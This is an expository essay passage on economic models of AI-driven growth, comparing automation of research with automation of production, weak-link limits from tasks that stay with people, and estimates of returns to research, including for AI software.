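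If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, as ChatGPT's dates suggest they have since 1950, the ceiling rises by about 2.4% a year. At 4%, roughly the pace in the computer industry, it rises by 5.7% a year. For it to rise by about 30% a year, machines would have to take over a fifth of the remaining tasks every year. Any of these rates, held constant, gives steady growth. Growth explodes only if the rate of automation keeps rising, so that machines take over the last human tasks within a finite time.

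A task that machines can never do eventually limits growth. Once it is the only task left for people, every worker is already doing it, so no more can move over from other tasks. Output can then grow only as fast as workers get better at the task or increase in number. Economists call this kind of drag on growth the Baumol effect.

How rich the economy would be by then depends on how much work stays with people. The following figures use the model's elasticity of 0.3 and its values for 2023, when machines did 81% of tasks and received 42% of income. They assume that displaced workers are equally good at the remaining tasks.

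| Tasks that stay with people for good | Highest possible output per worker |
|---|---|
| 19%, as in 2023 | 1.3 times the 2023 level |
| 5% | 8.5 times |
| 3% | 18 times |
| 1% | 85 times |

If machines never took over another task, even an unlimited supply of today's machines could raise output by only about a quarter. But if people kept only 3% of tasks, output per worker could rise 18-fold before reaching its limit, enough for 11 years of growth at 30% a year. A few permanently human tasks would therefore limit output but still allow a period of growth far faster than any in history. Growth in the coming decades depends mainly on how quickly machines take over the other tasks.

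### Disagreement about the pace of automation

Critics of the weak-link argument mostly accept its logic but expect faster growth than it predicts. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double the rate in the "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario. The forecast assumes that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. People would then no longer be the weak link, so the elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter.

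Bayesian Investor points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, and so contain little of the recent progress in AI. Unlike older machines, which learned one job at a time, modern AI systems apply what they learn in one task to others. As evidence of faster progress, Bayesian Investor cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which show them completing longer and longer tasks on a computer. He extends the trend to physical work based on some recent research on robot dexterity. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a robot that can fold a shirt in a laboratory is still a long way from one that can rewire an old house at a reasonable price.

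Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay with people for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. A company that builds robots, chips and power stations needs electricians, but it can expand without automating kindergartens. If machines could do everything in that part of the economy, that part could keep growing on its own, even if people still looked after the young and the old. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent this, because it uses the same list of tasks to produce everything, including research and new machines.

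Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism. In the model, each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task they can do, but inventors would concentrate on the tasks that hold production back, where a better machine would earn the most. However, companies have had good reason to automate scarce and expensive work since 1950, and the measured pace already includes their efforts. The criticism has more force if AI makes it easier to target these tasks, for example by designing a machine for a particular job in weeks instead of years.

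Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve faster than the rest of technology improves. Davidson and colleagues instead treat software and hardware as separate fields with much higher returns to research. This difference helps explain why they simulate explosions within 6 to 16 years, while even Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario takes about 40. Jones and Tonetti also base the returns to research on the past, but AI may change those returns by helping scientists find and combine earlier results.

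Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a third way of doing tasks, alongside people and ordinary machines. On its own this would change little, because the model already counts anything that replaces a person as capital. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they took over human tasks sooner than other machines have.

Some shortages would remain even if all human work were automated. AI cannot create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist points out, and organisations and governments may be slow to change. Bayesian Investor expects weak links in energy rather than labour after 2030. The model does not treat land or energy as separate inputs, so its explosive scenarios may be too fast for reasons unrelated to the work left to people.

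## The case that automating production matters more than automating research

Bayesian Investor's forecast of 30% growth depends on robots that can do ordinary work, and very little on faster science. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett develop the same idea in Epoch AI's article on broad automation. They think AI that automated only research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but that the same technology would be worth more in offices, shops and factories, which employ far more people than laboratories.

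In a discussion of the Epoch AI article, Barnett restated the claim as a comparison of elasticities. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, while a 1% increase in research spending raises it by perhaps a fifth as much. Many growth economists use returns to research of about 1/3, but even then research would have only half the effect of labour. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

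The elasticities are for equal percentage increases, though, and 1% of all workers is a much larger group than 1% of researchers. If AI supplied the equivalent of 1% of the workforce, these AI workers would raise output by 0.6% in ordinary production. In research they would increase the labour available by 20%, which at an elasticity of 0.12 would eventually raise output by about 2.2%. The first AI workers would therefore raise output more in research. By the same figures, additional AI workers would raise output more in ordinary production once research labour reached about four times its original size, or about ten times if the elasticity is 0.3. Companies would probably switch to production sooner, because most of the benefit of research goes to others.

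### What the record of past growth leaves out

Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is an official estimate that research paid for by private firms added only about 0.2% a year to American TFP between 1988 and 2022. TFP as a whole grew by 0.8% a year and labour productivity by 1.9%. They add another 0.2% for public research, so research accounts for half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth. About half of labour productivity growth came from workers having more capital.

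The official figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, covers only spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to other firms. If a company invents a drug and a competitor builds on it to make a better one, the estimate includes the competitor's gain but not the inventor's own profit. The Bureau's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that the estimate leaves out a firm's own gains because productivity statistics already count researchers and laboratories as inputs, and their cost roughly equals the value of the research to the firm that pays for it.

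The accounts therefore record the inventor's own gain separately, as part of the contribution from growth in the economy's stock of research. That growth added about 0.1% a year to labour productivity between 1987 and 2017, according to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

The 0.2% also depends on an assumed rate of return. The Bureau multiplies the growth of the private research stock by a return of 30% a year, taken from studies of individual firms and projects. For public research it assumes 10%, since much of that work has no commercial purpose. On this basis, *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018) attributes only 0.05% a year of productivity growth to public research.

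Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) reach a far higher figure by tracing how productivity changed after large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies. They estimate returns of 140% to 210% on government research outside defence. Erdil and Barnett relied on this work when they attributed a quarter of postwar TFP growth to public research. The December 2025 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper puts the share at a fifth.

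With these corrections, research accounts for about a quarter of labour productivity growth instead of a fifth. A larger problem is that growth accounting credits the whole benefit of a better machine to investment, even if research made the machine possible. If research caused all TFP growth, as many growth models assume, research and the investment it encouraged would account for about two-thirds of labour productivity growth.

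Much innovation doesn't appear in research statistics. A manager who finds a faster way to load lorries, for example, raises productivity without doing any R&D. Erdil and Barnett argue that because such improvements arise in ordinary work, they are a reason to deploy AI widely. But an AI system capable of research could make many of them too, so past spending on formal research is a poor guide to the value of automating the thinking behind innovation.

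### If machines do the work in production

Trammell and Korinek compare the two kinds of automation within one set of equations, which makes their argument less dependent on how statisticians classify past growth. In the simplest case, machines can replace workers completely in producing goods, including more machines. The machine stock then grows at

growth of machines = share of output reinvested × output per machine − wear and tear

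Nothing in this equation runs short as machines multiply, so the diminishing returns to capital in today's economy disappear.

The growth rate depends on how much a machine produces. Suppose the economy reinvests a quarter of its output and 5% of machines wear out each year. If a machine produces its own value in a year, the economy grows by 20% a year. If it takes three years, roughly as capital does today, growth is only 3.3%. But any improvement in the machines now raises the growth rate itself. If machines improved by 1% a year, growth would rise from 3.3% to 5% after 20 years and almost 9% after 50.

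Natural resources would slow this down. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5%. If it stayed at 5% and machines did all the work, TFP growth of 1% a year would eventually support output growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% per person when capital's share is a third. If resources became impossible to replace, they would eventually stop growth, but Trammell and Korinek consider that limit distant. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight.

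Growth therefore accelerates under almost any standard assumptions, although not always quickly. This depends above all on machines being able to replace labour across production, which Jones and Tonetti expect to take many decades.

### If machines do only the research

Automating research alone has a weaker long-run effect than automating production, because output still depends on the number of people. In the long run, technology still grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. When people do the research, effort grows at the population growth rate, n, so if r is 1/3, technology grows at n/3.

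When machines do the research, effort grows with the capital stock, which grows with output. Output rises with both population and technology, so research effort now grows at n plus the growth rate of technology, g. Therefore

g = r × (n + g), and so g = n × r ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 1/3, this is n/2. Adding up the rounds of feedback gives the same result. Population growth contributes n/3, and the machines bought with the resulting output contribute a third of that, or n/9. The next round contributes n/27, and the sum approaches n/2.

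Before the economy settles at that rate, progress could surge as capital moves into research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' capacity has been doubling every ten months.

The temporary burst of faster progress can last several decades. Suppose research effort jumps tenfold, the population is constant, λ is 1 and β is 3, and technology has been improving by 1% a year. The rate of improvement jumps to 10%, falls to 3.3% after ten years and returns to 1% after 45, when technology is more than three times as good as at the start.

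### Three further brakes on automated research

Some research has to happen in sequence. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many AI systems analyse the results. If every line of research contains such steps, technological growth has a maximum rate, and adding researchers only brings growth closer to it. The historical data cannot rule this out, because they show the ratio of λ to β but not whether both are high or low. Better technology might raise the maximum, for example by replacing some trials with simulations, but Trammell and Korinek consider the size of this effect speculative.

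Private research also has to be profitable. Aghion and colleagues' model, in which innovations replace each other too quickly to earn back their cost, is one of many in which profitability limits research. In many of these models, research already uses only capital, yet growth does not explode because there is a shortage of profitable opportunities rather than of researchers. This limit should matter less for public research, which does not need to earn a profit. Governments could also pay companies for innovations that would be replaced too soon to earn back their cost.

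The third brake is learning by doing. Factory operators learn which parts fail by running the machines, and even many brilliant AI researchers could not deduce all of this in advance. If research needs such information, research can grow only as fast as the economy that supplies it. This brake supports Erdil and Barnett's position most directly, since wider use of AI in production would provide the missing experience. They make a similar argument about AI software, where better ideas may be of little use without more computing power to test them.

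### Which would come first?

Automated research might still make automated production possible. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines able to do all human work are feasible in principle, so faster research would bring them sooner. If such machines would otherwise take another 50 years of progress at 1% a year, the burst described above would produce the same progress in under nine years. Automated production would then keep growth accelerating, which research alone could not have done.

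Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over many jobs that are more routine than research before it can do all of a researcher's work. They went through 14 tasks that make up the job of a medical scientist and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. The argument is strongest for laboratory science and weaker for AI research, most of which takes place on computers.

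*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research could be automated early. AI researchers are expensive to employ, their field has little regulation, and AI companies know the work well and have their own records of it to train on. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The reply adds that Erdil and Barnett discuss a feedback loop in software but not one in chip technology, which accounts for most of the weight in Davidson and colleagues' condition for an explosion.

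If AI systems doing research designed the robots that later did most of the world's work, growth accounting would attribute nearly all the growth to the robots. Erdil and Barnett could then be right that most of the output came from automating production, and the economists who emphasise research could still be right that automated research started the growth.

### How GATE combines research and production

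Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes both channels. In the model, the economy spends on chips and on research into better chips and software. Training AI with more computing power increases the range of tasks it can do. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers" on those tasks, and part of what they produce pays for more chips and research.

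Research in GATE improves only AI. The model holds TFP constant, so AI cannot speed up progress in medicine, materials science or any other field. One practical reason is that adding general research would often make output infinite in finite time, which would prevent the model from calculating how much the economy should invest.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do about 50–70%. When they changed the model so that investors were uncertain about AI's potential, research had lower returns and displaced workers could not change tasks, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

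These results are consistent with the weak-link argument. Tasks in GATE are complements with an elasticity of about 0.6, so even an unlimited supply of AI workers for 30% of tasks could raise the economy's total labour input only about 2.5 times, enough for about five years of growth at 20%. The growth in GATE therefore depends on AI taking over further tasks in quick succession, and on the assumption that enough computing power can automate every task.

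The model's short-term results are not credible. It puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about half of what all the world's workers earn, and growth in 2027 at 23%. Potlogea and Ho call the growth figure extremely unlikely and cannot fully explain the investment figure. The accompanying overview, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that digital workers in the model can do physical jobs without the robots they would need in reality. GATE shows how automating production could drive an explosion, but it leaves out most research, so it cannot show that production matters more than research.

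Korinek and colleagues include general research in their scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme one, AI raises GDP by 32%, but faster innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1%. Nearly all the gain comes from AI doing existing work. They say their estimate for innovation is probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, and four years is too short for most new ideas to have much effect.

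### How to tell the three positions apart

The positions predict different sequences of events.

| What to observe | Research leads | Human tasks hold growth back | Production leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signs | AI software and chips improve faster without faster growth in human effort or spending | AI does more tasks but output barely accelerates | AI takes over many ordinary jobs before science speeds up |
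| Spending on computers and robots as a share of the economy | may stay small until late | stays flat or falls as prices fall | rises steeply |
| Main source of faster growth in the accounts | TFP | little faster growth for decades | capital, including AI systems |
| Labour share | stays well above zero if only research is automated | falls slowly | falls towards zero |

Slow growth in the next few years would be consistent with both of the first two positions. Trammell and Korinek note that an explosion that begins inside AI research would give little warning in ordinary economic data. Spending is more informative, because automated production cannot lead growth without enormous investment in machines. But a boom in AI investment would not be enough evidence by itself, since companies may be building ahead of demand. AI systems would also have to earn a growing share of national income by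 doing work that people used to do.

If growth comes mainly from automating production, output could explode without an explosion in TFP. In GATE, output grows by more than 20% a year while TFP does not grow, because additional digital workers are counted as inputs. Erdil and Barnett expect TFP to accelerate as people in a larger economy learn from experience, but they see this more as a consequence of rapid growth than as its cause.

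## How fast the returns to research diminish

Whether automated research could become self-reinforcing depends most on r, the returns to research. Davidson and colleagues set r at 0.32 for general research and 5 for computer chips. These values match the estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured how much progress the American economy gets from each researcher.

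### Progress per researcher

Their measure is a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ effective number of researchers

This ratio would stay constant if a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a fixed rate, but it falls if ideas get harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues count effective researchers by dividing spending on research by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If such workers earn $100,000, a company that spends $30 million on research has 300 effective researchers, whether it employs 100 brilliant scientists at three times that wage or 150 ordinary ones with a great deal of equipment. For the whole economy, they use the official figure for investment in intellectual property, which includes software, films and books as well as research.

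By this count, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5% a year. If there is no parallelisation penalty (λ = 1), this decline implies a β of about 3.1, which means that research productivity halves each time technology improves by 25%, and that r is 1/3.1, or 0.32.

The best-known case is Moore's law. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase in research effort is just over four doublings, and it came with more than 20 doublings of transistor density, or about five per doubling of effort (an r of about 5). In the economy as a whole, a similar increase in effort came with fewer than two doublings of technology. The returns to chip research are about 15 times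 as high as in the whole economy, even though research productivity has fallen faster for chips, by about 7% a year.

Research productivity can therefore fall rapidly even when returns to research are high. A feedback loop depends on how much harder research becomes with each doubling of the technology, and for chips it becomes only about 15% harder.

The figure of 5 depends on counting transistors. If doubling the number of transistors made a chip only 41% more useful for AI, returns measured in usefulness would be half as large, and the threshold for an explosion would rise from 13% to 20% of tasks.

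Research effort on corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, and approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of about five. These cases are useful because crop yields and drug approvals are easier to measure than TFP. Measured TFP growth can slow merely because services, whose output is hard to measure, make up more of the economy.

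Studies of single products have the opposite weakness. Researchers may exhaust one line of work and move to a new one, as engineers did when they turned from steam engines to electric motors. A study of steam engines would then find fewer new ideas, even if engineers were as inventive as ever. The figures for the whole economy include such moves, and they also decline.

### Have researchers become less able?

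The research workforce has grown so much that employers may have had to recruit less talented people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. If so, part of the fall in research productivity comes from this decline in ability, and that part would stop once research no longer took a growing share of the workforce.

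Most of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of higher education. About 10% of American workers had a college degree in 1960, and about 37% did by 2017. The share of graduates working in research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%, so research became slightly more selective among graduates, but graduates had become a much less select group.

Ability cannot be observed directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In their model, people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research, depending on what they are good at. They fit the model to the rise in pay inequality among graduates since 1960 and to what happens when people change jobs. Researchers who leave research earn about 8% less than those who stay, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than average. Graduates who move into research earn nearly 20% more than those who do not.

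The estimate relies heavily on the assumption that all of the rise in pay inequality among graduates reflects a wider spread of ability. Some of the rise could instead have come from technology or globalisation rewarding some skills more than before, in which case ability fell by less. The model also holds the distribution of talent in the population fixed, so it leaves out the able women and minorities who faced barriers to a scientific career in 1960 and whose later entry should have raised average ability. In its favour, the model implies that the pay advantage of graduates would have been 32% higher if their average ability had not declined, close to the figure of about 30% that an earlier study found using different methods.

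In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that does not depend on pay. Among Americans first surveyed in 1997, scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than scientists and engineers first surveyed in 1979. Other workers' scores did not change in this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent.

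The patent evidence is less conclusive than the test scores because it cannot fully separate ability from experience. New inventors may have more to learn before they reach the frontier of their field, which would make them less productive early in their careers even if they were just as talented. But in a newer version of their paper, which uses data up to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu's main estimate is still that average ability has halved.

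Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, so weaker researchers should count for less because they should be paid less. But if the average graduate has become less able too, the wage they divide by has risen more slowly than the price of a given amount of talent. Their count would then overstate the growth of research effort, much as a headcount does.

### What the correction does to r

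The number of American researchers has grown by about 2.6% a year since 1960, but after allowing for their declining ability, effective research effort has grown by only about 1.4% a year. The parameter r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so the correction raises r by 85%, however fast technology has grown.

Ekerdt and Wu illustrate this with TFP growth of 1.5% a year. Most of the figures mentioned so far are lower, so the table also shows the calculation for lower growth rates.

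| TFP growth that research produced | r, counting heads | r, allowing for ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% a year | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 0.9% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1.2% | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 1.5% | 0.58 | 1.08 |

The threshold for an explosion from fully automated general research is about 0.6. Every figure in the table is below that threshold without the correction, but the correction raises all but the lowest above it. The claim that general research gets harder too quickly to sustain an explosion therefore depends largely on assuming that today's researchers are as able as those of 1960.

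Critics of the idea that discoveries are becoming rarer often attribute slow growth to other causes, such as heavier regulation, a shift towards services, or less competition. These matter for r because measured growth would then understate what research achieved. Jones and Tonetti put TFP growth in private business at 1.2% a year since 1950. If other causes reduced growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, research produced 1.5%, and the bottom row applies. But it is just as plausible that measured growth overstates what research achieved. If formal research produced only half of measured growth, as Erdil and Barnett believe, the top row is closer to the truth.

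The American figures may also leave out relevant researchers, because American firms use ideas from Germany and Japan. Ekerdt and Wu report that the total number of researchers in 18 rich countries doubled between 1980 and 2010, while TFP in those countries grew by about 1% a year before 2000 and more slowly in the mid-2000s. This implies an r of about 0.4 before correcting for researchers' ability. The correction used for the United States would raise it to nearly 0.8, although nobody has estimated how far researchers' ability fell across all of these countries.

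### What counts as harder

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by their measure, which counts progress in percentages, but questions why that measure should be the benchmark. Suppose a team adds one unit to the level of technology every year. This is a 1% improvement when the level is 100, but only 0.5% when the level is 200. By their measure, the team's research productivity has halved, although it still adds as much each year as before.

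In the ideas production function, this case corresponds to a β of 1. Before the correction for ability, the 1.5% example gives a β of 1.72, so researchers add less and less even in absolute terms. After the correction, β is 0.93, and researchers of constant ability add slightly more each year than they did in 1960. On the corrected numbers, one could reasonably say that ideas have not become harder to find.

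For automated research, however, percentages are the right measure. Machines are bought with output, and a 1% improvement in technology pays for about 1% more machines, whether the economy is large or small. If each machine adds the same absolute amount to the level of technology, its percentage contribution shrinks as technology improves. The choice of benchmark changes whether ideas seem scarce, but r is 1/β (when λ is 1) either way.

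### What steady growth cannot reveal

All of these estimates assume that λ is 1. They would be equally consistent with a large parallelisation penalty, because long-run growth depends only on the ratio of λ to β. Ekerdt and Wu's appendix also shows this for their model.

In two hypothetical economies, research effort has always grown by 3% a year and technology by 1%. Economy A has a λ of 1 and a β of 3, while economy B has a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.6. Both have an r of 1/3, and an economist who studied their histories could not tell them apart. Then AI multiplies research effort by 100 overnight in both economies, and effort continues to grow by 3% a year.

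| | Economy A (λ = 1, β = 3) | Economy B (λ = 0.2, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology just after the jump | 100% a year | 2.5% a year |
| Technology compared with its old path after 10 years | 3.0 times | 1.15 times |
| After 50 years | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Eventually | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |

Economy A gets most of the benefit within a decade. In economy B, the researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, so the benefit to science might be hard to notice for years. But progress in B makes further progress only slightly harder, so its small initial gain keeps growing for more than a century.

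This is why Trammell and Korinek say that automated research would speed up growth only if the work is highly parallelisable. The value of λ determines whether people alive when research is automated will see much of the eventual benefit.

The same uncertainty affects the timing of an explosion. Suppose r is 1.2 for AI software and AI does all the research, so progress accelerates. In the equation for a self-improving machine, the exponent ω is λ − β. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.75, ω is 0.15, and progress that starts at 110% a year reaches infinity after about six years. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but ω is 0.05 and it takes 18 years. The difference could be even larger, because a low λ would also make the initial jump in progress smaller when the AI researchers arrived.

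In principle, economists could separate the two exponents by studying what happened when research effort suddenly rose or fell. But research spending usually changes by only a few per cent a year, and its results appear after long and varying delays. Wartime programmes such as the Manhattan Project did raise research effort suddenly, but they also differed from ordinary research in their urgency and in the talent they could call on.

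### Returns to software research

Software research alone could cause an explosion only if its returns were above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that they probably are, because AI software seems to improve faster than the number of people working on it grows. Tom Davidson wrote it with Daniel Eth, so it is not independent of the model by Davidson and colleagues.

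Most of the evidence on progress measures how much less computing power AI systems need to reach a fixed standard. The pace varies widely between fields.

| Type of software | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training (2012–2019) | 16 months |
| Language models, training (2012–2023) | 8 months |
| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| Playing Go, training | 4 months |
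| Language models, cost of running (since 2021) | 3.6 months |

The figure for training language models has an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. It also understates software progress because it leaves out improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, which often improve performance on a particular kind of task as much as five times the computing power in training would. The figure for running costs overstates software progress, because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lowered those costs. Forethought takes a middle value of about six months.

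Even the six-month figure may understate progress, because measures of efficiency miss new abilities. For example, training with human feedback turned systems that imitated internet text into useful assistants, and that improvement can't be expressed as a reduction in computing power.

AI researchers may happen to work in a field where algorithms improve unusually fast. In a survey of algorithms of all kinds, nearly half the families showed essentially no improvement on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year. Estimates of returns based on today's most successful software draw from the top of that range, and progress might slow if AI came to depend on a different kind of algorithm.

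Research effort is harder to measure than software progress. If both software and effort grow steadily, r is the time effort takes to double divided by the time software takes to double. The next table gives r for several combinations of doubling times. The seven-month row uses the growth of the world's AI computing power as the measure of effort. The other two rows show what r would be if effort meant the number of researchers and that number doubled every one or two years.

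| Research effort doubles every | Software doubles every 8 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 months | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Returns are above 1 in eight of the nine combinations, which seems to favour an explosion. But the rows that count people attribute all the progress to researchers, including any that came from a vast increase in the computing power available for their experiments. The row that counts computing power leaves out the researchers' contribution.

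Counting computing power as an input to research, alongside researchers, lowers the returns that matter for a software explosion. Suppose the two contribute equally, and that the number of researchers doubles every year, computing power every seven months and software every six months. Then r for both inputs together is about 1.5. But if the supply of chips is fixed, AI can multiply only the researchers, who account for half of the effort. The returns to adding researchers alone are about 0.7, so progress would slow down instead of exploding. If researchers accounted for two-thirds of the effort, the returns would be about 1.1, and progress would speed up. Nobody knows the true share, and a small error in estimating it is enough to change the conclusion.

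Headcounts also miss changes in the quality of researchers, as Ekerdt and Wu's argument implies. A field that doubles in size every year or two may attract better people as its pay and prestige rise, in which case effective effort has grown faster than the headcount and the true returns are lower than headcounts suggest. It may instead run short of experienced people, which would make the true returns higher. The estimated fall in ability among American researchers since 1960 doesn't help determine which is happening, because it comes mainly from the spread of college education.

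Taken together, this evidence makes returns of about 1 a reasonable central guess for software, with a wide margin of error on either side.

### From human researchers to machines

The thousandth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, so expanding automated research would not lower average ability the way recruiting more human researchers can. The estimates of returns that correct for declining ability are therefore the relevant ones for AI, though the uncorrected estimates may better predict what would happen if a country sent more of its people into science.

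AI systems also differ from human scientists in how they are trained. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of scientists has to start again and study for longer before contributing anything new. A company trains an AI system once and can then copy what it has learned. If long training accounts for part of the fall in human research productivity, β would be lower for machines and r would be higher.

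Automating research could raise or lower λ. Copies of one AI system may all try the same promising idea first, which would waste most of their effort, whereas human researchers differ in background and taste. But copies can also share every result immediately and divide up the work as rival laboratories would not.

Above all, a surge of machine researchers would be far outside past experience. American research effort took about eight decades to grow 23-fold. An AI company could multiply its automated researchers by that factor within a year or two, and historical estimates of r don't show how much of the extra effort would be wasted.

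An experiment could measure this directly, at least for software. A laboratory could give teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an AI system the same research task, such as reducing the computing power needed to train a small language model. If 100 copies made progress ten times as fast as one, λ would be 0.5, and if they were only 2.5 times as fast, it would be 0.2. Each team would then continue from its own results, so the laboratory could see how quickly progress slowed as the software improved. If a team's progress had slowed by half once it had doubled the software's efficiency, β would be 1. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of computing power for each team would separate the contribution of the AI researchers from that of computing power.

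Such a test would take weeks or months, whereas the present estimates rely on decades of data. The results might not carry over from small models to the largest ones, where a single training run can take months. They would also apply only to the kinds of research that the AI systems could already do. In medicine or materials science, an equivalent test would need laboratories and patients as well as computers, and would last about as long as the research itself.

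## How much of research AI can take over, and what would still hold it back

The returns to research measure how much technology advances for a given increase in research effort. How much extra effort AI could supply is a separate question, because research involves many kinds of work and AI may be able to do only some of them. For example, even if an AI system could read a thousand papers in a minute, a biology experiment would still be delayed until someone had grown the cells.

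### Benjamin Jones's model

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) treats research as a list of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and writing up the results. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones who works with Tonetti.) In the paper's model, a laboratory or a whole field divides a fixed budget between people and machines so as to make the fastest progress. How much AI speeds up that progress depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them per dollar, and how easily more of one task can make up for less of another (the elasticity of substitution).

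"Machines" here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff, so labour's share is two-thirds. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines become unlimitedly productive, the formula is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (fraction of today's human tasks that people still do × 2/3)²

Suppose AI takes over no new tasks, but machines become perfect at the ones they already do. Progress becomes 1.5 times as fast because machine work no longer slows it down. The laboratory can also spend its whole budget on staff, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If AI then takes over half of the human tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, as in Charles Jones and Tonetti's model, and the speed-up quadruples to 9. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, the speed-up is 225, and if it takes over all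 of them, the speed-up has no limit.

AI's productivity will have limits, so the table also shows what happens if research machines become 10 or 100 times as productive for their cost. The table assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
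| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

These are increases in the initial rate of progress per dollar of research spending, and they would shrink as ideas became harder to find. With a β of 3, as in the earlier examples, a ninefold speed-up would eventually leave technology about twice as advanced as on its old path, and a 225-fold speed-up would leave it about six times as advanced. These estimates ignore any feedback from higher output.

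### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that people consider the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when other things are also in short supply. In Benjamin Jones's model, the return to a small improvement in machines equals the share of research spending that goes on them. If that share is a third, making machines 1% more productive at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by about 0.33%.

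The return falls as machines improve, because laboratories then need to spend less of their budget on them. It also falls if AI does only some of the machines' work. If AI accounts for half of that work, and telescopes, centrifuges and buildings for the rest, unlimited intelligence would speed up progress by only 44%. Growth in living standards of 1.8% a year would rise to about 2.6%. Jones calls that acceleration "economically meaningful". Over 150 years, it would make people about 50 times richer, compared with 15 times at the old rate.

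It would still fall far short of the tenfold acceleration that Jones requires of "transformative" AI. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of today's human research tasks to achieve that, however capable it was. Powerful AI, which Amodei has described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would therefore not produce a tenfold acceleration if more than half of research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

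All these figures are very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.3, the value that Charles Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, unlimited AI that did half of human research tasks would speed up progress 4.8 times, and AI that did 90% would speed it up 48 times. With an elasticity of two-thirds, progress would speed up 27 times and 3,375 times, respectively.

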